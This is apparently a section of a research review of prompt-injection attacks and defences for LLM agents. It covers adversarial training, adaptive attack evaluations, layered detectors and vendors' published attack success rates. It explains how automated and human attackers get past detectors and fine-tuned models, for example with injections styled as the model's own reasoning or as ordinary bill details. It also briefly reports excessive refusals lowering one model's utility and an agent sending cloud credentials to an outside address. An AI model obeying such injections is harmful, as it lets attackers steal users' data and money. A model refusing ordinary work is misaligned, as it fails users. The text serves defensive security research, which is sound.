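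In a smaller experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker was also learning than when its weights were fixed. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections in training GPT-5.6. When tested on kinds of attack, datasets and a whole domain (agentic coding) held out of this training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Label errors and ambiguous cases made a perfect score impossible on some of these tests. Even so, the training clearly generalised to unfamiliar attacks but didn't stop all of them.

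GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which few other organisations could afford. Academic groups are trying to make smaller attackers more effective. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that models trained on a handful of handwritten templates don't generalise beyond them. They therefore reward their attacker for variety. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDeL*, think training on a fixed set of obvious injections teaches a model to look for surface cues, so their attacker concentrates on injections that fit plausibly into the user's work and take effect several turns later.

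Training a model against an attacker that also learns doesn't guarantee a good result. Chen and colleagues point out that the reported improvement from ARLAS, another recent method of this type, is only about 1% on AgentDojo's static attacks.

### The Gemini 2.5 case

Google published its procedure for fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions, along with tests in which the attacker adapted to the trained model. Shi and colleagues built the training data in three steps.

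They first generated many realistic conversations in which an assistant uses tools to read mail, open a calendar or summarise documents. The conversations contained several kinds of simulated private information. They varied the conversations so that the model would not learn a defence that worked in only one setting.

The team then generated attacks with TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, the three automated methods it had also used to test guardrails. Each produced a few successful injections. In a fourth method, Linear Generation, the team gave these to a language model as examples and had it adapt them to new situations, which produced many thousands more.

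The last step was to produce a correct response for each successful attack. The team reran each attacked conversation with the warning against revealing private information added to the prompt, and kept the responses in which the attack now failed. The user-instruction classifier then removed any response that still tried to follow the injection, leaving those in which the model did what the user had asked. Because a Gemini model had written these responses, they stayed close to its normal style, which reduced the risk that fine-tuning would damage its other abilities.

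The team fine-tuned Gemini on these conversations and responses by supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the given response. It also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the third step because the model generates its own responses during training. Some tools, conversations and private data appeared only in the tests. The published results cover two tools, email and the calendar, and only email was in the training data.

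The team first tested the models on 1,799 prompts with injections it had optimised on Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the attack methods against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best injection from each method extracted the user's passport number.

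| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Email (in training) | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 |
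| Mean | | 89.4% | 42.1% | 47.2 |

Shi and colleagues describe the result as a reduction of about 47%, which matches the fall in the mean success rate in percentage points; the relative fall was 53%. The effect varied widely between attack methods. Beam Search, which adds random tokens, almost stopped working, but the two methods that write natural language still succeeded 62% of the time on average, down from 91%. Their output also looks the most like an ordinary email.

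The training carried over to the calendar. Average attack success fell by about 47 points for each tool, but it started higher for the calendar and so ended at 51%, against 33% for email. The training didn't consistently increase the number of queries needed to find a successful attack. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.5 and 4,320 for Gemini 2.0, while Actor Critic needed more queries than before on email and fewer on the calendar.

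Gemini 2.5 is also generally more capable, so fine-tuning isn't the only difference between the two columns. Shi and colleagues suspect that this added capability made the success rates of the natural-language attacks fall less than they otherwise would have. The same attack methods were used to generate the training data, so the results don't show how the model would do against a completely different method. The team says it would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests, and it recommends this fine-tuning only alongside other defences.

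### Does the training make models worse?

Shi and colleagues say that their training caused no noticeable loss of capability. Their main published evidence is that the trained Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models with a score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers. The score shows that the model was good, but not how it would have scored without the adversarial data. A chat leaderboard also provides little evidence of whether an agent still acts on useful text in an email.

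However, Shi and colleagues cite four studies of language models that found a small but noticeable drop in utility (Liu et al., Lu et al., Sheshadri et al. and Yu et al.). Earlier, Tsipras and colleagues found settings in which robustness and accuracy inherently conflict. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which StruQ and SecAlign lost utility under attack.

The Llama results above may explain part of the disagreement. When Chen and colleagues trained on searched injections with DPO, the score on AlpacaEval2, which measures how well a model follows instructions, fell from 24.0% to 19.4%. With the SecPO loss it was 23.7%, the same as for the undefended model. The larger Qwen model showed no such drop under either loss. So the drop seems to be avoidable, and to depend on the loss function and perhaps on the model. It is also easy to miss, because gains on other benchmarks mostly offset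 it. In the same comparison, Llama's average across six general benchmarks fell only from 47.3% to 47.1%.

### What the training assumes

All these methods depend on the training attacks being representative of later ones. Training against an attacker that learns widens the range of attacks covered, but real attackers can look for those it missed. Chen and colleagues examined the attacks that still worked on their best model, 140 from DTaP-Bench and seven from AgentDojo. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a project's documentation required an unrelated piece of insecure code, and the agent wrote it while also completing the repair the user had asked for. In 75 of the 140 DTaP-Bench cases, the user's task still succeeded, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

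The methods also assume that attackers can't imitate the source markers. Software can enforce this for the reserved tokens, but it can't stop an attacker from writing text that looks like a trusted message. Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on style to decide who wrote a passage. GPT-Red discovered injections written in the style of the model's own reasoning, and they worked on many models. Once developers know about such an attack, they can train models to resist it. In a chat test of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

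The marker must also be correct. Chen and colleagues assume that the trusted text has already been identified, and they exclude cases where the agent has to identify it. If a user pastes a passage containing an injected instruction into her request, the passage is marked as hers, and a model trained to follow the markers is likely to obey the instruction.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that a model can learn to reject injected instructions without also rejecting useful instructions in data. Using information in data is easier. In one AgentDyn task, the user tells the agent to check the rating of the shoes she bought and to order another pair if it is below 4.0. The SecPO-trained Qwen model read the rating of 3.2 in a tool result and acted on it. It completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, as many as the undefended model.

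Security may reduce utility more in other models. On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured a utility of 70.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83.3% for GPT-5.5, a gap of eight tasks out of 60. They attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals. They also compare Opus with the undefended Qwen model, which scored 71.7%, but that difference is a single task.

The colleague's email asking for a signed form back is harder still, because it contains a real instruction. The training pairs in SecAlign and SecPO teach the model to ignore all inserted instructions, so a model that learned this perfectly might not sign the form. Chen and colleagues say that getting a model to follow such an instruction only when it is consistent with the user's request "remains an open direction".

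## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most of the low attack success rates in the last three sections come from static attacks. But an attacker whose email has no effect can rewrite it and try again. Adaptive tests allow for this, and they often find far higher rates. In a static test on AgentDojo by Meta SecAlign's developers, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but a later adaptive attack on the model succeeded 96% of the time.

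The second figure comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, as security engineers have done since the nineteenth century.

### Goal, access and budget

An attack success rate measured with adaptive attacks means little unless the tester states the attacker's goal, access and budget. The goal should be an action that ordinary code can check, such as emailing private data to the attacker's address. When Shi and colleagues tested Gemini, they didn't count an attack as successful if it only produced text that looked like a function call.

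Access means what the attacker can see while he prepares his text.

| Access | What the attacker sees | When this is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | Everything inside the model or detector | The model or detector is a public download |
| Scores (grey-box) | Outputs, plus probabilities or a detector's confidence | A service returns scores or lets the attacker estimate them |
| Outputs only (black-box) | What the agent writes and which tools it calls | The attacker has his own account with the same assistant |
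| Success only | Whether the money or the data arrived | The attacker can only send text to strangers |

The attacker's budget covers queries to the defended system, computing power and people's time. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search 800 queries per case and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can beat in a day isn't secure in the way cryptography is.

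The tester also has to decide whether the attacker writes one injection for everybody or a new one for each case. Let $s(z,c)$ be 1 if injection $z$ achieves the goal in case $c$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Z$ be all the injections the attacker could find with his access and budget. Over $n$ cases,

$$\max_{z \in Z} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} s(z,c) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \max_{z \in Z} s(z,c)$$

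The left side is the ASR of the best single email the attacker could send to every user. The right side is the ASR when the attacker can tailor an email to each case, and it's never lower than the left. Any real test underestimates both, because no search covers every injection in $Z$, and a static test includes only a handful.

### Running the test

The studies below suggest a procedure along these lines:

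1. Run the benchmark's static attacks with the defence switched off and then with it switched on. If the undefended agent already resists nearly all of them, they can't show whether the defence does anything.
2. Let an attacker revise his text against the whole defended system. The main automated classes are gradient-guided search over tokens, search directed by a language model, and attacker models trained by reinforcement learning.
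3. Also run attacks optimised against the undefended model, and report whichever result is worse for the defence.
4. Give human testers the same goal and tell them how the defence works.
5. Read the successful attacks, and a sample of the failures, by hand.
6. Report the false positive rate and the utility of the same configuration, with the same detector threshold.

The second step needs the whole system because an injection succeeds only if it gets past the detector and also steers the agent. Attacking the detector alone will make it look weaker than it is in use, because the result will count texts that get past it but fail to steer the agent.

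A tester who wants the ASR of a universal injection should also develop the injection on one set of conversations and test it on another. Otherwise it may work only because it fits the examples used to write it. Shi and colleagues used this method with 2,000 synthetic conversations, each with its own private data.

Reading the results by hand matters because automated attackers exploit mistakes in the scoring. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. A high score earned this way is not evidence that the defence failed. Errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Protect AI's detector sometimes flagged the secret that the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it from the tool result, so no attack could have reached the goal. Nasr and colleagues left those goals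 out of the ASR for that detector.

### Eight defences on two small agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, ran what they believe was the first adaptive study of injection defences for agents. They tested eight:

- Protect AI's detector
- a language model prompted to detect injections
- a perplexity filter
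- a warning in the prompt
- delimiters around the tool result
- sandwiching
- paraphrasing of the tool result
- adversarial fine-tuning

The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 100 test cases came from the InjecAgent benchmark. In half of them the attacker tried to make the agent take a directly harmful action, and in the other half the attacker tried to steal data. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence, and used gradient-guided search.

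Once the attacker adapted, every defence had an ASR above 50% on every agent it was tested on. Before that, adversarial fine-tuning had cut the ASR on Vicuna from 56% to 12%. The undefended Llama agent had followed only 9% of the original injections, so the adapted attacks succeeded more than five times as often against the defended Llama agent as the original attacks had without a defence.

The detectors caught few or none of the attacks adapted to evade them. Protect AI's detector flagged 61 of the 100 original attacks on each agent, but only 1 of the adapted attacks on Vicuna and 10 on Llama. The prompted detectors flagged 34 and 72 of the originals and none of the adapted attacks. The perplexity filter caught 65% of attacks from an ordinary token search, but only 1% when Zhan and colleagues switched to a search that produces readable text.

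An attack usually worked best against the defence it was designed to beat. A tester who reuses an optimised attack from someone else's paper is therefore still running something close to a static test.

The test conditions were very different from those of a deployed product. The attacker could see the weights of every model, the models were small even for early 2025, and each defence was used on its own. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defences affected ordinary use, so we can't tell from their figures which of the eight is the best choice. The test was easy on the defences in one respect, because the attacks were optimised only for the agent's next action. This optimisation did little to raise the attacks' success at the second step of data theft, in which the agent sends the stolen data out.

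### When the adaptive attack does worse

Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, a much stronger model. They ran the three attack methods described earlier (Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP) against the undefended model and then against the model with each defence, which gave 24 pairings of defence and attack method.

The adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 pairings. Actor Critic and Beam Search each did so against five defences, and TAP against six. In the other eight pairings, knowing the defence seemed to make the attacker less successful.

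Knowing the defence can't make the best possible attacker do worse, because he could always reuse the text he wrote for the undefended model. Shi and colleagues suspect that the search failed. An automated search improves a text by making changes and keeping those that raise its score. A defence can make the score so noisy or flat that the search can't tell which changes help, even though a successful injection exists. The same injection may be easy to find on the undefended model, where the score rises smoothly, and still work when the defence is switched on. Researchers found the same effect, called gradient obfuscation, in image classifiers, where it made several weak defences look strong.

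This is why the procedure has a third step. Testing with only the adaptive attack would have overstated the defence's strength in a third of these pairings, and testing with only the other attack would have overstated it in many of the rest.

The warning against revealing private information did fairly well, holding adaptive TAP to a 10.8% success rate. But all 24 pairings used the calendar and passport scenario, which the warning fits closely. Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers probably overfit to such simple attacks.

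They also report that developing a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost the attacker less than $10.

### Twelve defences and 500 human testers

Other groups tested fine-tuned models in 2025. Pandya and colleagues attacked StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the weights and broke both. Jia and colleagues found that existing defences, including these two, were less effective than their developers had reported.

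Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, then ran the broadest study so far. They published it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. Of the twelve defences they tested, ten target prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. For eight of the ten, a language model directed the search for a successful injection, proposing new ones using the results of earlier ones. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the results for seven of the eight, with the undefended agent for comparison. The last column shows the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the search failed.

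| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 47% | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 69% | 14 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 |
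| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 71% | 20 |

The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, is itself a model. The adaptive attack succeeded against it in 96% of cases, with a median of 37 queries. When Nasr and colleagues reran AgentDojo's static attack, it succeeded in 5% of cases, compared with the developers' figure of 2%, but that difference is trivial compared with the adaptive result.

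An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning made a model defended by StruQ produce the attacker's chosen phrase in every case. Against DataSentinel, the attack aimed to make the defended model do a different text-classification task from the one it had been given. It got past the detector every time, and the defended model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would have.

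Nasr and colleagues claim that their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences they tested, though people often cite the study as showing this for all twelve. PIGuard is the clearest exception, at 71% on Gemini. MELON's result depends on what the attacker knows. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

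The agent matters as much as the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate stayed below 90% against every defence, but it was only 75% with no defence at all. It was well below 75% with Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor, so these may have given real protection at this budget. However, each search ran only once, and Nasr and colleagues mention that results vary a lot between runs. They believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

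PIGuard was relatively successful, but with it in place the Gemini agent completed 39.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 74.2%. Prompt Guard 2 barely affected task completion but provided almost no protection. Many of the successful injections didn't openly try to override the user, and Prompt Guard 2 isn't trained to detect injections of that kind.

The human study was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each with a fixed user task, attacker's goal and model. Some challenges used one of five defences and others used none, and participants weren't told which. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text. Shorter successful texts earned more points.

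Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search for attacks on 29 scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search attempted once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A large crowd is therefore very likely to include someone who finds a working attack, but a single tester isn't necessarily better than a program.

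The claim that people always succeeded also depends on what counts as success. In the competition, a participant scored only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. Nasr and colleagues dropped the requirement to complete the user's task from their headline figures, to match the criterion for the automated attacks. Their detailed results show a success rate of 0.0% for three of the 30 defended challenges, probably because they keep the stricter condition.

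Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Participants succeeded more often with Prompt Guard 2 in place than without it on five of the six models. A detector can hardly help an attacker, so people with different skills must have attempted the two versions. Differences in skill may also have affected MELON's better result, a fall from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, but a drop that large does suggest that MELON made attacks harder to write.

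### A smaller budget and less feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running and learns only how often each injection succeeded. A language model uses the earlier attempts to write a new one, six times for each combination of a goal and a place where the injection can be written. Each attempt has to work for every user task in which the agent reads that place, so the attacker can't tailor it to a single request. Because each attempt is tried on all of those tasks, six attempts can still mean dozens of runs of the agent.

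PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's static attacks on all five models in the main tests. These are the results after the attacker adapted, over 389 cases:

| Agent's model | Adaptive ASR, no defence | Adaptive ASR, PIGuard | Utility, no defence | Utility, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 47.4% |
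| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% | 63.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 47.4% |

The rise from zero to 28.0% is the most notable result, but it comes from the oldest of the five models. On the others, ASR with PIGuard stayed between 0.8% and 10.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all attacks without a defence, so PIGuard could stop few more, and it interrupted ordinary work. In one case on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker's text read like the normal details of a bill. PIGuard found no sentence that looked like an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

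Other filters also did worse under this attack on GPT-4o-mini. The ASR rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a language model trained to remove injections, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI's detector. In some pairings the adaptive ASR was lower than the static one, because Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be new. A real attacker could reuse the old text, so the higher figure is the better estimate of the danger.

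They also sorted the results by how much the user's request left open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount of a bill, and 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever some document said. The last group had only 24 cases, and one of the six task suites showed no such pattern. Still, the order makes sense, since an agent that expects to find its task in a document has less reason to doubt what it reads there. A test that uses only precise requests will probably make a defence look more effective than it is.

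Some of the AutoDojo team built PIGuard, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its weakness. They also helped build ROPE, one of the out-of-band defences that did best in the study, so independent tests of ROPE would be useful.

### How much can a real attacker do?

Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro in one study and 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, and AutoDojo removed only the sentences that PIGuard flagged. But much of the gap probably comes from what each study allowed the attacker, and researchers disagree about which assumptions are fair.

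Ma and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker with full knowledge can break most of these defences, but they regard this as a result about what is possible in principle and argue that a realistic attacker sees much less. They also say that the earlier results relied on feedback from human experts, which nobody can reproduce at scale. Nasr and colleagues, however, report the human and automated attacks separately and say that the automated search found its strategies without human guidance.

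Seeing a detector's scores may help an attacker less than one would expect. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote texts that no longer steered the agent. The test covered one defence with six attempts, and a longer search might make better use of the information.

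The number of queries is also a weaker objection than it seems, because an attacker can open an account with the same assistant and send the test emails to himself, rather than attract attention by sending 800 strange emails to one person. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. A provider can make this harder by limiting how fast an account can run the agent or by watching for accounts with many failed injections. Shi and colleagues deliberately left such controls out of their tests, so their results cover only the model and its defences.

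The 2025 study's least realistic assumption is probably that the attacker knows the user's request and can develop each injection for that one task. Someone who emails thousands of strangers doesn't know what they will ask their assistants, so the same text has to work for most of them. In AutoDojo's travel suite, letting the attacker optimise for each request separately raised the ASR from 8.6% to 15.7%.

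The right attacker budget depends on the deployment. An attacker like AutoDojo's is a fair model for a shopping assistant whose attackers put little effort into the injections they write in product reviews. An agent that handles a company's payments might attract someone who knows its routine requests and will spend weeks on one injection, so its developer should plan for results closer to those of Nasr and colleagues.

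These figures can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues say this of their own results, because they tested each defence with an attack chosen to suit it and, where they could, on its original benchmark. Even within AgentDojo, a defence that lowers ASR may also halve the agent's utility. A comparison is fair only if every defence runs on the same model and tasks, has its threshold set to the same false positive rate, and is attacked with equal effort.

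### Developers who tested their own defences

Some developers did run adaptive tests and report that their defence survived. DataSentinel had done well in three such tests before the reinforcement-learning attack beat it. Ma and colleagues recall a similar result for image classifiers, where Tramèr and others in 2020 broke thirteen defences whose developers had all tested them adaptively. Even honest developers may stop looking for weaknesses when their own attacks fail, while an outsider has reason to continue.

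The SecPO-trained Qwen model has a better claim to robustness than most defences, partly because its training injections came from a search for attacks against a model that was itself being trained. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when their training included this kind of search, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search. The evidence would still be much stronger if an outside team had tried to break the Qwen model for a few months and failed.

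The same applies to WARD, which none of the studies above tested. In training, its attacker makes five attempts per case, fewer than the typical successful search needed against any defence in the 2025 study.

### What a surviving defence has shown

An adaptive test can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure. Suppose an attacker fails in all 80 test cases. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false positives, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this attack, with this budget, would succeed in less than about 4% of similar cases. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. Testers should therefore report the attacks used and the attacker's access, budget and goal along with the ASR, and give the false positive rate and utility at the same settings.

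A reader can often spot a weak test from the paper alone. These are the most useful signs:

- The only attacks are the ones that came with the benchmark, or the developers ran a general-purpose search without adjusting it to the defence.
- The undefended model already resists the attacks. AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so on that model any defence would have scored a perfect zero.
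- The adaptive attack does worse than the static one, and nobody explains why.
- The search stopped early. Against DataSentinel the attacking model made almost no progress at first and then improved suddenly, so a shorter run would have made the detector look secure.
- The developers measured security at one detector threshold and false alarms at another.
- A language model decided which attacks had succeeded, and nobody checked its decisions.
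- Outsiders can't try the defence for themselves. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to release their code in a form that people can easily attack by hand, and to spend some time trying to break it themselves first.

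## Running several defences together in a deployed agent

A developer can use a classifier, a fine-tuned model and a guardrail together. In the email example, the classifier scans the newest message, the fine-tuned agent may ignore an instruction that gets through, and the guardrail can still stop the forwarding call if the agent obeys. Attackers have beaten each of these defences separately. How much harder the combination is to beat depends mostly on whether the layers fail on the same attacks.

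### When misses multiply and false alarms add

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of injections and wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. The table shows their combined error rates if their errors are independent, and the possible range if they aren't.

| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, possible range | False alarms, independent | False alarms, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
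| Flag if either detector flags | 1% | 0–10% | 1.99% | 1–2% |
| Flag only if both flag | 19% | 10–20% | 0.01% | 0–1% |

The attractive figure is the 1% in the second row. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

where $m_1$ is the share of injections that one detector misses and $m_{2|1}$ is the share of those that the other misses too. Under independence $m_{2|1}$ is 10%. But detectors trained on the same public datasets will tend to miss the same polite, businesslike injections. If $m_{2|1}$ is 60%, the pair misses 6%. A developer can measure it by running one detector on only the injections that got past the other.

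In the worst case, both detectors miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless inputs. The pair misses as many attacks as one detector alone and raises twice as many false alarms. For an agent that reads 30 harmless tool results, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 26% to 45%.

These figures are all averages over a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who revises one text until it gets past both detectors has a text that the pair misses every time, so a second detector can only make that text harder to find. Suppose each detector independently misses a tenth of his drafts. He needs about 10 drafts to get past one detector and about 100 to get past both, provided he learns only whether the whole attempt worked. If he can tell which detector stopped him, he can work on getting past one and then the other, which might take closer to 20 drafts. It therefore makes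 sense not to tell the sender of a blocked message which detector blocked it.

Layers that examine different things should overlap less. A classifier that reads the email and a guardrail that reads only the user's request and the proposed call have little input in common. But both can still trust the user's own message, and all layers that do so fail together when that message is malicious. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences are anchored to what the user wants, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch.

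### A warning and a fine-tuned model

Shi and colleagues also combined the warning against revealing private information with fine-tuning in their calendar and passport test. Under the TAP attack, the attack success rate was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% for the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% with both defences.

The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding it to Gemini 2.5 cut the attack success rate by 88 percentage points, while changing the model with the warning in place cut it by fewer than five, or 23 of the 500 test cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 10.2%, so the defences together did slightly better than expected if their effects were independent. But the fine-tuning may not explain those 23 cases, because Gemini 2.5 is also the more capable model.

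The test is also very narrow, covering one tool, one kind of secret and one attack method, and the attacker needs only one extra function call. The warning closely fits this attacker's goal and would probably do much less against an injection meant to make the agent delete files or pay a false invoice. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they ran TAP afresh against the combination, and if they reused injections written for something else, 6.2% is too low. They also don't report how often the combination obstructs ordinary requests.

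### An attacker who keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 5%, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 14 attempts. If another layer cuts $p$ to 0.5%, the attacker needs about 138 attempts for the same chance.

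Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 differ from this formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

The likely reason is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 7.5% in 63% of cases and never succeeds in the other 37%. The formula then gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published figures. A model with two adjustable numbers can't prove that the cases divide this way, and a new kind of attack might break the 37%. But it does show that a flattening curve isn't evidence that attacks are becoming less effective across all cases, because the attacker may already have broken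 every case that his collection of attacks can break.

These three figures, for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan ran itself. Narisetty and colleagues and VentureBeat both wrongly attribute them to tests in coding environments with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports Shade coding results for 1 and 200 attempts, with attack success rates of 0.3% and 10.0% with extended thinking (the model's longer written reasoning) and 0.7% and 17.5% without it. Gray Swan reports one set of ART results for indirect injections and another that also includes direct injections and jailbreaks. The 63% may come from the combined set, so it needs checking before anyone quotes it as a rate for indirect injection.

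The same card describes a layer of defence that helped against a single attempt but not against repeated attempts. When Shade attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a graphical interface, without extended thinking, Anthropic's added safeguards cut the success rate of one attempt from 28.4% to 18.9%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. That increase is probably noise, but the safeguards no longer reduced the success rate.

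An attacker can also repeat an injection by sending it once to each of many agents. If an injection has a 0.2% chance of working and reaches 100,000 agents through a newsletter, the expected number of victims is 200. That number is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, and limiting retries against a single user would not reduce it.

### What developers report about current models

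The system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped using ART because its models were at or near the top score. The containment article reports an ART attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% after one attempt and 5–6% after 100. That looks like a large improvement on Opus 4.5, though the figures are comparable only if they cover the same set of attacks.

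Anthropic now uses a benchmark that it built with Gray Swan, other model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. People wrote the attacks in a competition, and the organisers kept these because they worked on several models.

| Model | ASR after 1 attempt | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
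| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | not given | 43.9% |

This comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic published it and it includes Anthropic's own models. However, Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards and the other models through public services that may have had some, a choice that worked against Claude. The attacks are far better than AgentDojo's, but they were all fixed in advance, so the results cover only static attacks.

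The card also compares Claude with and without added defences. In coding and computer use (operating a graphical interface), the added defence is a set of probes that inspect tool results for injections. In the browser test, it is auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, first without and then with the added defences. All the models used extended thinking.

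| Model | Coding, 40 scenarios | Computer use, 14 scenarios | Browser, 129 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 11 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 → 15 | 7 → 8 | 81 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 9 → 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 → 11 | 4 → 3 | 71 → 0 |

Probes alone left many of the weak scenarios vulnerable, while the pair protected nearly all of them. But the tests differed in more than the number of layers. Shade made 200 attempts per coding or computer-use scenario, and had developed its coding attacks on earlier models. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it), with 10 attempts per scenario. Anthropic designed and ran the browser test itself, and the card doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode.

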